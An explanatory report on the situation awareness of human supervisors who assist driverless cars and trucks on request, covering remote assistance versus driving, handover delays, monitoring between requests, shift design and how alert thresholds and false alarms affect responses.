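# Situation awareness of human supervisors who step in only when an automated system asks for help

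## What on-call supervisors do and what they need to know

Many automated systems, including today's driverless taxis and trucks, run with nobody watching them and call a human when they meet a problem their software cannot resolve. The human on call, or supervisor, may be hundreds of miles away and may have helped a different vehicle a minute earlier. To help, the supervisor needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

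A driverless car might come to a construction site where the traffic cones are in an unusual pattern. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it, detects the cones but cannot determine which lane they close. The car stops and sends a request, or escalation, to an operations centre. Someone there looks at live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D graphic of the objects its sensors have detected, perhaps rewinds the video, and answers that the cones close the left lane. The ADS weighs the answer against its own sensor data and drives on. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explainer from the driverless-taxi company, describes nearly this exchange, except that the ADS keeps working on the problem while it waits and usually solves it before anyone replies.

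A supervisor's answer can also be wrong. *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic* (Hawkins, 2021) describes a Waymo minivan in Chandler, Arizona, that got stuck at an intersection where cones blocked its lane. When a roadside crew arrived, the van started to drive away, then pulled over and blocked a three-lane road. In a statement printed by Vice, Waymo said that its remote team had given the van incorrect guidance. The trip failed, but by the company's account the van stayed safe throughout.

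### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Companies differ in what they let the person at the centre do. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), by a group from German research institutes, universities and suppliers, reports that researchers use several names for the same task and the same name for several tasks. The paper starts from two definitions in SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. In remote assistance, a human at a distance (the remote assistant) responds to some event by giving a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. In remote driving, a human at a distance (the remote driver) steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

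Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving in doubtful cases by dividing the vehicle's software into three stages. The software builds a model of the vehicle's surroundings in the "sense" stage, chooses a manoeuvre and a path in the "plan" stage, and turns the path into steering and braking in the "act" stage. The human is assisting if their input enters at the first or second stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. This distinction doesn't depend on the equipment the human uses. Someone who turns a steering wheel to indicate "go around that object" is still assisting if the software treats the movement only as a hint about the object.

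The test sorts current practice fairly well. Telling the car which lane the cones close is an input to sensing, and proposing a path around them is an input to planning. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only information and advice, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey to several companies. Tesla's reply to the senator describes advice as the normal case and direct control, which is remote driving however brief, as a last resort. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and use it only up to 10 mph. Waymo's reply describes a tool that is harder to classify. A specially trained agent can use it to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and does not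 count it as remote driving. Shi and colleagues might or might not agree, depending on where in the software the prompt enters, which Waymo's letter doesn't specify.

Monitoring, meaning watching the data a vehicle sends, often appears as a third type. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of the other two, because a person can monitor well only when they know what to look for. A remote driver has to monitor all the time, but a remote assistant may answer and look away, provided that the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it was designed. Shi and colleagues make one exception, which is directly relevant to the blocked lane. If the assistant marks an area as drivable where the ADS had detected an object, the ADS may disregard the object and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable there, so the assistant has to keep watching. In their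 letters, the companies rely heavily on the assurance that the ADS rejects unsafe advice. Shi and colleagues' framework is conceptual and they did not test a real system, but their exception identifies where that assurance is weakest, since the assistant is involved because the ADS's own reading of the scene was in doubt.

Assistance can also be reactive, when the vehicle requests it, or proactive, when a human notices a need, such as a defect that calls for switching the ADS off. Proactive assistance therefore requires someone to be watching. On-call supervisors mostly give reactive assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and the company says that the agents do not continuously monitor any of the cars. German law calls the remote assistant a technical supervisor and likewise requires no continuous watching,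 only action when the vehicle requests support. Since December 2025, Germany has also permitted remote driving, under an ordinance limited to five years.

A person who works this way starts every request out of the loop: not following or controlling the process, and therefore without current knowledge of it. (People assigned to watch an uneventful process can drift into the same state.)

### Three levels of awareness at a blocked lane

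Most researchers cite the definition of situation awareness that Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, published in 1988. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) apply her three levels of situation awareness to driving, and the levels also fit the construction site easily.

Level 1 is perception. The supervisor has to notice the cones, the arrow board, the worker in the road, the oncoming van and the wet surface, because missing any of them causes errors at the later levels.

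Level 2 is comprehension, in which the supervisor weighs these elements against one another. A row of cones that slants across the left lane probably closes it, while a gap in the row may be an entrance for construction vehicles. The worker's raised palm may be a signal to the car or to the digger's driver. Mutzenich and colleagues illustrate why machines struggle at this level. A human driver may edge forward through a crowd blocking the road but would not if it had gathered around an injured person, and the cameras would deliver much the same picture in both cases.

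Level 3 is projecting what will happen next, such as whether the van will reach the narrow stretch before the car has left it, or whether the worker is about to step back into the lane. In a second article, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues stopped video clips of driving scenes and had ten viewers describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next, which roughly correspond to Levels 2 and 3.

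How much situation awareness a supervisor needs depends on the question the system asks. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* lists Gawron's definition, "knowledge relevant to the task being performed", which is a useful reminder that more awareness is not always better. To say which lane the cones close, a supervisor needs Levels 1 and 2 for a handful of mostly motionless objects. To propose a path that uses the oncoming lane, the supervisor also needs Level 3 for everything that moves. A remote driver needs all three levels continuously until the car is clear of the obstruction.

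The mix of questions changes as the machines improve. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. The company reported these figures itself and did not give the totals behind them. If other fleets follow the same course, simple questions about cones will become rarer and supervisors will see more scenes that require comprehension and projection.

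### What the supervisor does not get from the vehicle

Endsley's model of situation awareness developed around people who were physically present, such as pilots and drivers. Mutzenich and colleagues accept its three levels but argue that a remote supervisor has to reach them with poorer information.

A driver judges speed partly by feeling the braking, the slope of the road and the grip of the tyres. The supervisor feels none of these and has to judge speed from the video, which is hard. Sound arrives in reduced quality, if at all, and competes with office noise. Depth is also harder to judge, because a forward camera gives less motion parallax (the way near things shift against far ones as the viewer moves) and compression removes fine detail. The supervisor sees only what the cameras cover and the screen happens to show, and so can miss a cyclist whom a driver would notice in peripheral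 vision and turn to look at.

Supervisors also need to know the history of the trip. Endsley describes situation awareness as an ongoing process in which a person accumulates knowledge over the course of a mission, but on-call supervisors join with none of that knowledge. They did not see the warning sign 300 metres back or the three cars ahead all turning off. Rewinding the video restores some of this history, but it takes time.

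Mutzenich and colleagues add that remote drivers lose embodiment, the sense of being in the vehicle. Remote drivers have compared the work to a game, and the worry is that people in no personal danger will underestimate risk. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to inspect something and forgot to turn it back. Thinking the camera faced forward, he drove the robot into the crowd, a mistake he would have been very unlikely to make if he had been sitting on it.

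The supervisor also gains some information. Cameras and other sensors can show what is behind the vehicle or beyond human sight, and a fleet can share data on what its other vehicles have encountered. But each extra feed takes attention to process, which adds to the supervisor's workload.

The article argues from research in neighbouring fields, and its authors say it is not a formal systematic review. Much of the evidence comes from ships, robots and drivers inside cars. It makes a strong case that these losses exist, but a weaker one about how large they are for a supervisor at a modern desk. The losses probably do not all matter equally. When a supervisor answers a question about cones for a stationary car, the missing feel of the road hardly matters, but poor depth perception and not knowing what happened earlier matter a lot. For a remote driver, the order may well be reversed.

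Ships, delivery robots and drones can also run by themselves, with a distant human stepping in when they reach a limit. On a ship in rough seas, the crew often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand, partly by the feel of the hull, which a remote operator can't feel. Delivery robots move slowly, but through crowded places that demand close attention. Mutzenich and colleagues use the term "awareness gap" for what the human has to fill in, a term that comes from a study of uncrewed aircraft by Drury and colleagues. The machines differ most in their fallback. A car can usually stop and wait, but a drone has to hover or land while its battery drains, and a ship without power drifts.

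### The stages of a request

A request begins when the ADS detects a difficulty. Motional's cars then stop safely or slow down, and send the request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. If no help comes, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue. For example, an Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that stopping has its own risks if the vehicle comes to rest in a line of traffic.

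The next stage is the waiting time, which runs from the request until a supervisor opens it. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect only to the vehicle that the software assigns them. Waymo matches each request with a free agent certified for that kind of task. In a post that Stanford CIS quotes, Waymo acknowledged that when a power cut disabled traffic signals, so many of its cars asked for confirmation at the dark junctions that a backlog formed and some responses came late.

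After a supervisor opens the request, the video has to arrive. Latency is the time information takes to travel between vehicle and supervisor, measured one way unless stated otherwise. Waymo reports median latencies of 150 to 250 milliseconds. Orientation time runs from the supervisor's first view of the scene until they understand it well enough to act. Published measurements range from a few seconds to more than two and a half minutes, though they cover quite different tasks and vehicles. The supervisor then decides, enters an answer and sends it. The automated driving system (ADS) checks the answer and either acts on it or rejects it.

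Handover delay is the whole time from the request until the human's answer or control takes effect, so it is the sum of these parts:

handover delay = waiting time + connection + orientation time + decision and input + return latency + vehicle's check

The seconds in the following table are invented, to illustrate the sum for the car at the cones.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds (illustrative) |
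|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The request sits in the queue until a supervisor opens it | 10.0 |
| Connection | The video stream starts and the first pictures arrive | 1.5 |
| Orientation time | The supervisor works out what the cones mean | 15.0 |
| Decision and input | The supervisor chooses an answer and enters it | 5.0 |
| Return latency | The answer travels to the car | 0.2 |
| Vehicle's check | The ADS tests the answer and starts to move | 1.3 |
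| Handover delay | | 33.0 |

With numbers like these, most of the delay comes from waiting and understanding, so a faster network saves almost nothing. Senator Markey's letter requested two intervals, one from the request until a human begins interaction and one from human intervention until the vehicle executes the instruction. Read literally, these leave out the time a person spends understanding and deciding, which is 20 of the 33 seconds in the example. Waymo replied with a single average from request to advice, "a matter of seconds", which includes the agent's review, but it did not say how much of that time the review takes.

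The sum is a simplification, because some stages repeat if the ADS refuses the advice, and the remaining stages drop out if it solves the problem alone. The sum also doesn't show how old the supervisor's knowledge is when the car moves. Suppose the supervisor last looks at the road in a picture that is already 0.2 seconds old, then spends five seconds entering a path. By the time the car pulls out, that look is 6.7 seconds out of date, and a van at 50 km/h has covered about 90 metres. The supervisor has to project at least 6.7 seconds ahead, or the ADS has to catch what has changed. Waymo's letter mentions a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then took it once it was clear.

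The last stage is the hand-back, when the automated system continues without the supervisor. At Waymo, the agent then returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. If the first car encounters more cones two streets later, its next request may well go to an agent who never saw the first set.

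## Deciding what supervisors watch between requests

After the hand-back, a Waymo agent has nothing to look at until another car asks for help. Waymo chose this arrangement, but other companies could have supervisors continuously watch live video from every vehicle in their care. Supervisors could also keep a light overview, typically a list or map showing where the vehicles are, how fast they are moving and whether any is late.

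The robotaxi company Zoox wrote in its reply to Senator Markey that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and helps when asked. It added that its remote assistants, whom it calls tacticians, are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends them a request. The monitoring sounds like the opposite of Waymo's policy, but Zoox does not explain what it consists of. The practical difference is small if tacticians keep a fleet map open in the corner of a screen, but their job is very different if they follow the camera pictures all day.

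Watching between requests could help because an ADS asks for help only when it detects a problem. Suppose a car interprets a slanting row of cones, with high confidence, as closing the right lane when they close the left. It sends no request, so an agent waiting in a pool never learns of the problem. Someone watching the video might catch the error, though research on people who watch automated processes gives good reasons to doubt that they would.

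### How people lose track of a process they are watching

The standard account, Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), attributes the loss of awareness to falling vigilance, complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and changes in the feedback a person gets. These could affect, for example, a monitor who starts a shift watching video from four driverless cars.

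Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites laboratory studies by Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that an automatic, audible alarm has to watch for unlikely faults instead. But it is then unclear who would notice if the alarm itself failed, as it does when the car misreads the cones and doesn't ask for help.

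As supervisors come to trust the automation, they check it less. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. After several hundred checks that found nothing, another check understandably seems like wasted effort. Managers can try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

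Passive viewing also leaves less in memory. According to Bainbridge, a person controlling a process keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions, ready for use in the next decision, rather than raw readings. A driver nearing the roadworks remembers having judged that the van behind is too close for hard braking. The monitor saw the same van but had no reason to conclude anything about it. Such knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process is doing.

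Finally, supervisors get little feedback, and automation can reduce it further by correcting for a fault as it develops. If a tyre loses pressure and pulls the car to one side, the software steers against the pull. A human driver would feel the pull in the steering wheel, but a supervisor watching by video sees the car driving straight and may learn of the problem only when the software can no longer compensate.

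A supervisor can watch the screen all morning and still be out of the loop. Bainbridge described this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She argues mostly from examples in process plants and flight decks, and reports no experiment of her own.

Unlike the monitor, an on-call assistant has not been watching the scene, so they have no awareness of it for boredom or misplaced trust to erode. The assistant knows they are starting from nothing, whereas the monitor may have a picture that is a minute out of date and take it for current, which could well be more dangerous than having no picture at all.

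An assistant can lose skill. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. An assistant who gets one really difficult scene a month has this problem as much as any monitor does. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Waymo requires its agents to recertify every six months and trains them on playback of recorded events. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns sessions that an agent could have handled better into simulations.

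### Experiments on automation and awareness

Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on human expertise, and then made the program fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. If they are right, telling supervisors to try harder will not help much, because the problem is having nothing to decide.

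Giving people back part of the work should help them maintain situation awareness. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied two ways of doing this in a simulated control task. One was an intermediate level of automation, in which the computer performs some functions and the person performs the others. The other was adaptive automation, which shifts control between them over time. People had better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions. Awareness and performance did not necessarily change in the same way, so designers cannot infer one from the other.

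That result is a concern for remote assistance, which divides the work the opposite way. The ADS monitors the road and carries out the manoeuvre, and the human makes a decision. However, the people in the experiment were involved in the task throughout, so the finding applies more directly to someone who monitors continuously than to someone who joins for twenty seconds.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) offers similar evidence, with faster responses on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. These laboratory studies are usually not large. A related experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had thirty participants.

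*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over later stages of a task (deciding and acting rather than gathering information) or does more of the work within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. But when the automation failed, people using more automated systems did worse, and their loss of situation awareness helped to explain why. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. According to slides published by NASA, transparency (letting operators see how the automation works) can reduce this harm because it supports awareness.

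Researchers dispute whether the effect carries over to skilled people doing real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They had given a more general reason for doubt in an earlier exchange with Kaber. They regard complex technological systems as different in kind from simple ones, think that experiments on parts of a complex system cannot reveal how the whole will behave, and would prefer to derive design principles from observations of complex work.

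Three of the meta-analysis's four authors were among those who replied. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limit what anyone can conclude from the nuclear study. Their argument has some merit, because a study may find no difference either because there is none or because it could not detect one, and the usual significance tests don't distinguish the two. Bayesian statistics can help by measuring how strongly the data favour "no difference" over a difference of a given size. Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that there is little evidence from complex work still stands, because if their experiment was not a proper test, the effect still needs one in that setting.

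Some evidence suggests that automation can improve awareness rather than reduce it. Parasuraman (2009) reports an experiment on supervising several uncrewed vehicles, in which people noticed changes more accurately, had better awareness and felt less workload with automation than without it. Adaptive automation, which came on when a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold, improved both change detection and workload more than automation that was always on. People with too much to do can use the attention that automation frees, but those who already have little to do gain nothing and their attention drifts. A designer can therefore predict little from the degree of automation without knowing how busy the operator was beforehand.

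Drivers of partly automated cars, who have to watch a system that steers and brakes for them, are probably the closest everyday equivalent of a supervisor who monitors continuously. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on these drivers as mixed. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

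Together, the experiments make it likely that a person who only watches will recover more slowly from a failure than one who has been doing part of the task. They don't show how much more slowly a trained professional watching real vehicles would recover. A fleet operator who relied on such a person to catch the misread cones would have only weak evidence that this would work.

### Intervening early or late

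A supervisor who sees a problem still has to decide when to act. Under management by exception, the automation runs the process and the human steps in only when something is out of the ordinary. Writing about air traffic control in 1999, Sidney Dekker and David Woods described the resulting dilemma, in which supervisors find it hard to justify stepping in early but have difficulty intervening if they wait.

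A car doing 50 km/h towards the cones covers nearly 14 metres every second. If the monitor needs ten seconds to understand the layout and enter a command, they have to begin about 140 metres before the cones. At that distance the car has not made a mistake and may be about to change lanes correctly. Stopping it would delay the passengers and perhaps surprise the driver behind, and nobody would know whether the stop had been needed. If the monitor waits until the car is plainly heading into the closed lane, 40 metres out, less than three seconds remain, which is too little time to understand the layout and enter a command.

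Monitors who are too cautious will be told so, because unnecessary stops appear in the trip records. They may naturally start waiting a little longer each time before stopping a trip.

When a car requests help, the human supervisor does not have to decide when to step in. The request is itself the reason to do so, and if the car has already slowed or stopped, a late answer is more often inconvenient than unsafe. Waymo's cars also request help in ambiguous situations where the automated driving system could confidently proceed. This lets them ask early, but many of the requests turn out not to matter, which may reduce agents' trust in them.

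The remaining problem is a car that makes a mistake without requesting help. Supervisors can catch some of these failures by keeping a light overview of the fleet, and software can do much of this work. It can flag a vehicle that has stood in a live lane for 90 seconds, or one that is crawling along a road where the rest of the fleet is moving normally. Bainbridge's advice to leave unlikely abnormalities to alarms applies here too. Such rules will not catch a car that drives smoothly into the wrong lane, and a human monitor will probably catch few of those either.

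### Ten trucks and fifteen participants

In a simulator study at Scania, the Swedish truck maker, fifteen people each used a light overview to supervise ten automated trucks running between two freight hubs. One screen showed a list of the vehicles with their speeds and delays, a map, a panel of alerts and a schematic view that spaced the trucks by time instead of distance. Participants had to keep the flow of trucks even and respond when a truck needed something. A second workstation on the same desk had a steering wheel and pedals.

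Five things could happen during the session of about an hour and a half:

| Event | What the system told the participant | What the participant had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks slow the trucks | Nothing beyond the delays in the list | Nothing |
| A puddle defeats the sensors | A request to drive | Drive through it, then give control back |
| A bathtub blocks part of the road | A request for permission, with a suggested path | Allow the truck to cross the side line |
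| A truck has to reach a loading bay | A request to drive | Drive it to the bay |
| A sensor fails and the truck slows to 30 km/h | An alert | Start a safe stop |

Participants treated switching between overseeing the fleet, assisting one truck and driving it as a natural part of the work. The researchers had expected the switches to be effortful, or at least slow, but the people running the test also judged them easier than that. The difficulty came from the problems participants had to solve. They found the loading bay stressful because the narrow field of view kept them from tracking what was around the truck. The roadworks, which produced no alert, were harder to diagnose than the events that came with a suggested action. Median workload ratings were slightly higher for these two events, but the differences were not statistically significant.

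This gives the light overview some support, but the finding about transitions rests on what participants and observers thought. Someone can feel that a switch went smoothly and still have missed the cyclist. Between events, the participants were also adjusting departures to keep the trucks evenly spaced, and they were thinking aloud for the researchers. Both would tend to keep a person active. A supervisor who only has the map open might find it much harder to switch to a single truck's situation.

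The sample also limits the finding. All fifteen participants worked for Scania. Eight developed automated-vehicle functions and three developed remote operation, so most knew far more about automated trucks than a newly hired supervisor would. Only one worked as a control-room operator, in a testing facility. The participants had about fifteen minutes of introduction and practice, and each worked alone on a single route.

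Several participants missed incoming alerts even though they knew that events were coming. Some were already bored after an hour and a half, and several expected the job to become boring in the long run. Several thought they could manage ten trucks as long as nothing else was going on, but worried about two problems arriving together. Workload ratings varied widely. Judging from the interviews, some participants found it a strain to act on too little information, while others found the work easy because they accepted whatever the system proposed. The researchers concluded that designers should expect a remote operator to be out of the loop some of the time, and should focus on helping the operator get back in.

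### Shifts, breaks and too little to do

Bainbridge described the job of an operator who has lost the skill to take over as "very boring but very responsible", and as among the worst kinds of work. In *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, Andersson and Söderman (2024) expect operators to mostly monitor, sometimes assist and rarely drive, depending on how a company organises the work. They argue that the tasks must cause neither fatigue nor boredom, since either can lead operators to handle a critical situation poorly. They also warn against giving people whatever tasks the engineers could not automate, which tends to create jobs with long empty stretches.

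The companies' replies to the senator give an unusual look at actual working hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four shifts a week | Lunch and further breaks, away from the workstation; lengths not stated |
| May Mobility | 8 h 15 min from start to finish, 6 h 55 min of it working | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
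| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch; more if the team lead agrees |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, for example 9 PM to 6 AM | Agents log out when tired; no fixed schedule stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | Regular breaks and lunch; lengths not stated |

The half-hour limit on vigilance concerns people searching a quiet display for something rare. On-call staff wait for requests instead, and as long as each request comes with a clear alert, they don't need to sustain that kind of attention. We therefore can't infer from the laboratory limit how long they can work well. The limit would apply fully to anyone who had to watch camera feeds, so a company that wanted continuous monitoring would have to rotate its monitors about every half hour. All the stated schedules have much longer stretches than that. May Mobility's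 agents work 75 minutes between breaks, and Tesla's three breaks, if evenly spaced, leave stretches of nearly two hours.

For on-call staff, the harder problem is the gap between requests. A night-shift agent may go twenty minutes without a request and then have to deal with a construction site where a worker is waving at the car. Aurora did not tell the senator how often its trucks request help, so an outsider cannot tell whether its twelve-hour shifts are exhausting or mostly idle. Long shifts mean fewer staff changes in a day, but they also mean that someone is answering trucks in the eleventh hour of a night shift.

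Most of the companies' rules address fatigue and distraction, and some of them may make boredom worse. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, Aurora restricts irrelevant conversation, and Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. These rules are sensible while an agent is handling a request, but they leave an agent who is waiting for one with almost nothing to do. Related work that an agent can drop at once would fill the wait better than a phone or a blank screen. Agents could review recorded sessions or practise on simulated scenes, which would also address Bainbridge's point about unused skills. A company could measure in a week whether this work would slow agents' responses to live requests.

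Break rules also depend on people admitting that they are tired. Waymo lets agents log out at will, and the system then stops assigning them requests. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility describes its fatigue measures as non-disciplinary. Tesla's letter is less consistent. Operators who report fatigue need not continue, but "drowsy or fatigued driving" brings immediate removal from duty and may end in dismissal. A sleepy operator may not know which rule applies and may decide to say nothing. Tesla also uses software to detect inattention, which helps when operators don't report fatigue.

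### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A company can find out whether its choice is working without waiting for an accident. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, treat the remote operator and the ADS as a team, using methods from control rooms in the nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime industries. They suggest that the team's coordination shows in its engagement rate, responsiveness and quality of work. They propose this model without data from a working fleet, and a company would have to decide how to measure each of the three.

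Responsiveness is the easiest to measure, but a daily average hides when it drops. It is more useful to compare how quickly agents open the first request after a long quiet spell with how quickly they open requests during a busy one, and to compare the first and last hours of a shift. If agents open requests noticeably later after half an hour of silence, the likely cause is underload, which longer breaks won't fix. Missed alerts should be counted separately, because several people in a simulator missed them within an hour and a half.

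Quality is harder to judge from the records. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional looks at how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Handling time may fall because agents are getting better, or because they have begun to approve whatever path the car proposes, as some of the Scania participants seem to have done. Supervisors can find out which by giving agents recorded scenes in which the proposal is wrong. They should do this in training, not on live traffic, because, as Bainbridge warned, artificially raising the rate of computer failures teaches operators to distrust the computer.

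Too much engagement is also a warning sign, because it can mean that supervisors don't trust the automation. Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. In a remote operations centre, the equivalent would be operators who work out every path from scratch or open the cameras of vehicles that haven't asked for help. Tesla's software prevents operators from opening other vehicles' cameras by connecting them only to vehicles it has assigned. That keeps them to their task, but it also makes it harder to notice when they stop trusting the cars to ask for help.

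For a fleet that pays people to monitor its cars, the most useful measure is how often the monitors are the first to report a car that is in trouble but hasn't asked for help. If passengers, police officers and roadside crews report most of these cars first, the monitors are not providing the protection they were hired to provide.

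## Designing the request for help

When no one monitors a fleet, it depends on its cars to report their own trouble. Designers have to decide how uncertain the automated driving system (ADS) should be before it requests help, and what the request should contain, since the request gives the supervisor their first idea of the scene.

### When the car should ask

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse how people and machines pick out rare events, sorts the ADS's decisions into four kinds. A request for help is a hit if the situation needs help and a false alarm if the car could have managed alone. When the ADS does not ask, the decision is a miss if the situation needs help and a correct rejection if the car manages alone.

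An on-call supervisor sees every false alarm and can usually deal with it in seconds, but never learns when the system fails to ask for help it needed. This is a reason to set a low threshold for asking, but doing so produces a surprising number of unneeded requests.

Suppose a fleet's cars meet 1,000 situations in which the ADS is somewhat uncertain, and 20 of them need a human. The ADS asks for help in 95 per cent of those 20 and in 10 per cent of the other 980. That produces 19 needed requests and 98 unneeded ones, so about 16 per cent of the requests are needed. The next table adds a looser and a stricter threshold for asking for help with the same software. All the figures are invented.

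| Threshold | Asks when help is needed | Asks when it is not | Needed requests | Unneeded requests | Misses | Share of requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 30% | 19.8 | 294 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 1 | 16% |
| Strict | 80% | 2% | 16 | 20 | 4 | 45% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes about four-fifths of the unneeded requests but quadruples the misses. Reducing both errors requires software that identifies more accurately which situations it can handle, because changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

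The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than an unneeded request. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the middle threshold does the least harm, equivalent to 148 unneeded requests (98 plus 50 for the one miss), against 304 for the loose threshold and 220 for the strict one. The strict threshold is best if a miss is only 10 times as bad, and the loose threshold is best if it is 500 times as bad. A fleet might sensibly use different thresholds for a car choosing a parking space and a car about to cross a tram line.

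The share of requests that are needed also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often situations need help at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) shows by calculation that, because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning device with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were not going to happen. The same arithmetic applies to driverless fleets. Suppose better software cuts the situations that need help from 20 to 5 in every 1,000, and the middle threshold still triggers requests in 95 per cent of situations that need help and 10 per cent of those that don't. The share of requests that are needed then falls from 16 per cent to under 5. Unless someone resets the threshold, better software therefore leaves supervisors with a larger share of unnecessary requests.

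Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier warning gives a driver more time to respond but is more likely to prove unnecessary, partly because the hazard may go away. If a car asks for help the moment it stops behind a delivery van, the van will often leave before anyone answers. Waiting five seconds before asking would avoid some of these requests but would delay help by five seconds whenever it was needed.

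No threshold helps with the car that confidently misreads the cones, because its ADS is never uncertain.

### How false alarms change people's responses

The calculations above assign the same small penalty to every unneeded request, but many in a row may also change how the supervisor treats the next request. Researchers distinguish compliance, how readily a person acts when an alert sounds, from reliance, how readily they leave a process alone while the alert is silent. The simplest prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

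Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. Two more groups had alerts that were 60 per cent reliable. One of these groups had alerts that tended to miss failures, and the other had alerts that tended to give false alarms.

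| Alerts | Time to first look at the gauges (busy periods) | Failures detected (busy periods) | Share of viewing time spent on the gauges (quiet periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 s after the failure | 92% | 13% |
| Perfect | 4.5 s after the alert | 100% | 6% |
| Tending to miss failures | 4 s after the alert | 58% | 19% |
| Tending to false alarms | 16 s after the alert | 42% | 11% |

Pilots who expected misses kept checking the gauges themselves, but looked immediately when an alert sounded. Pilots who expected false alarms were almost as slow to look as pilots with no alerts at all. They then checked the gauges for about 7.5 seconds longer before responding than pilots with perfect alerts did. Wickens and colleagues note that designers have generally preferred low alert thresholds, which produce more false alarms, the error that harmed detection more in this study. Each pilot had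 only ten failures to find, so the percentages are based on few events.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For most of them, a synthesised voice announced when the gauge went out of range. In one group, 32 of the 72 announcements were false. Those students took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with a perfect aid. They also tracked the target worse while the voice was silent, even though it never missed an out-of-range reading and they had little reason to look at the gauge.

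In another group the voice missed 32 of 40 failures, but when it spoke, the students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. So misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. An earlier drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens had suggested the same pattern, but its measures were too weak to be conclusive. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and so distrust the aid as a whole.

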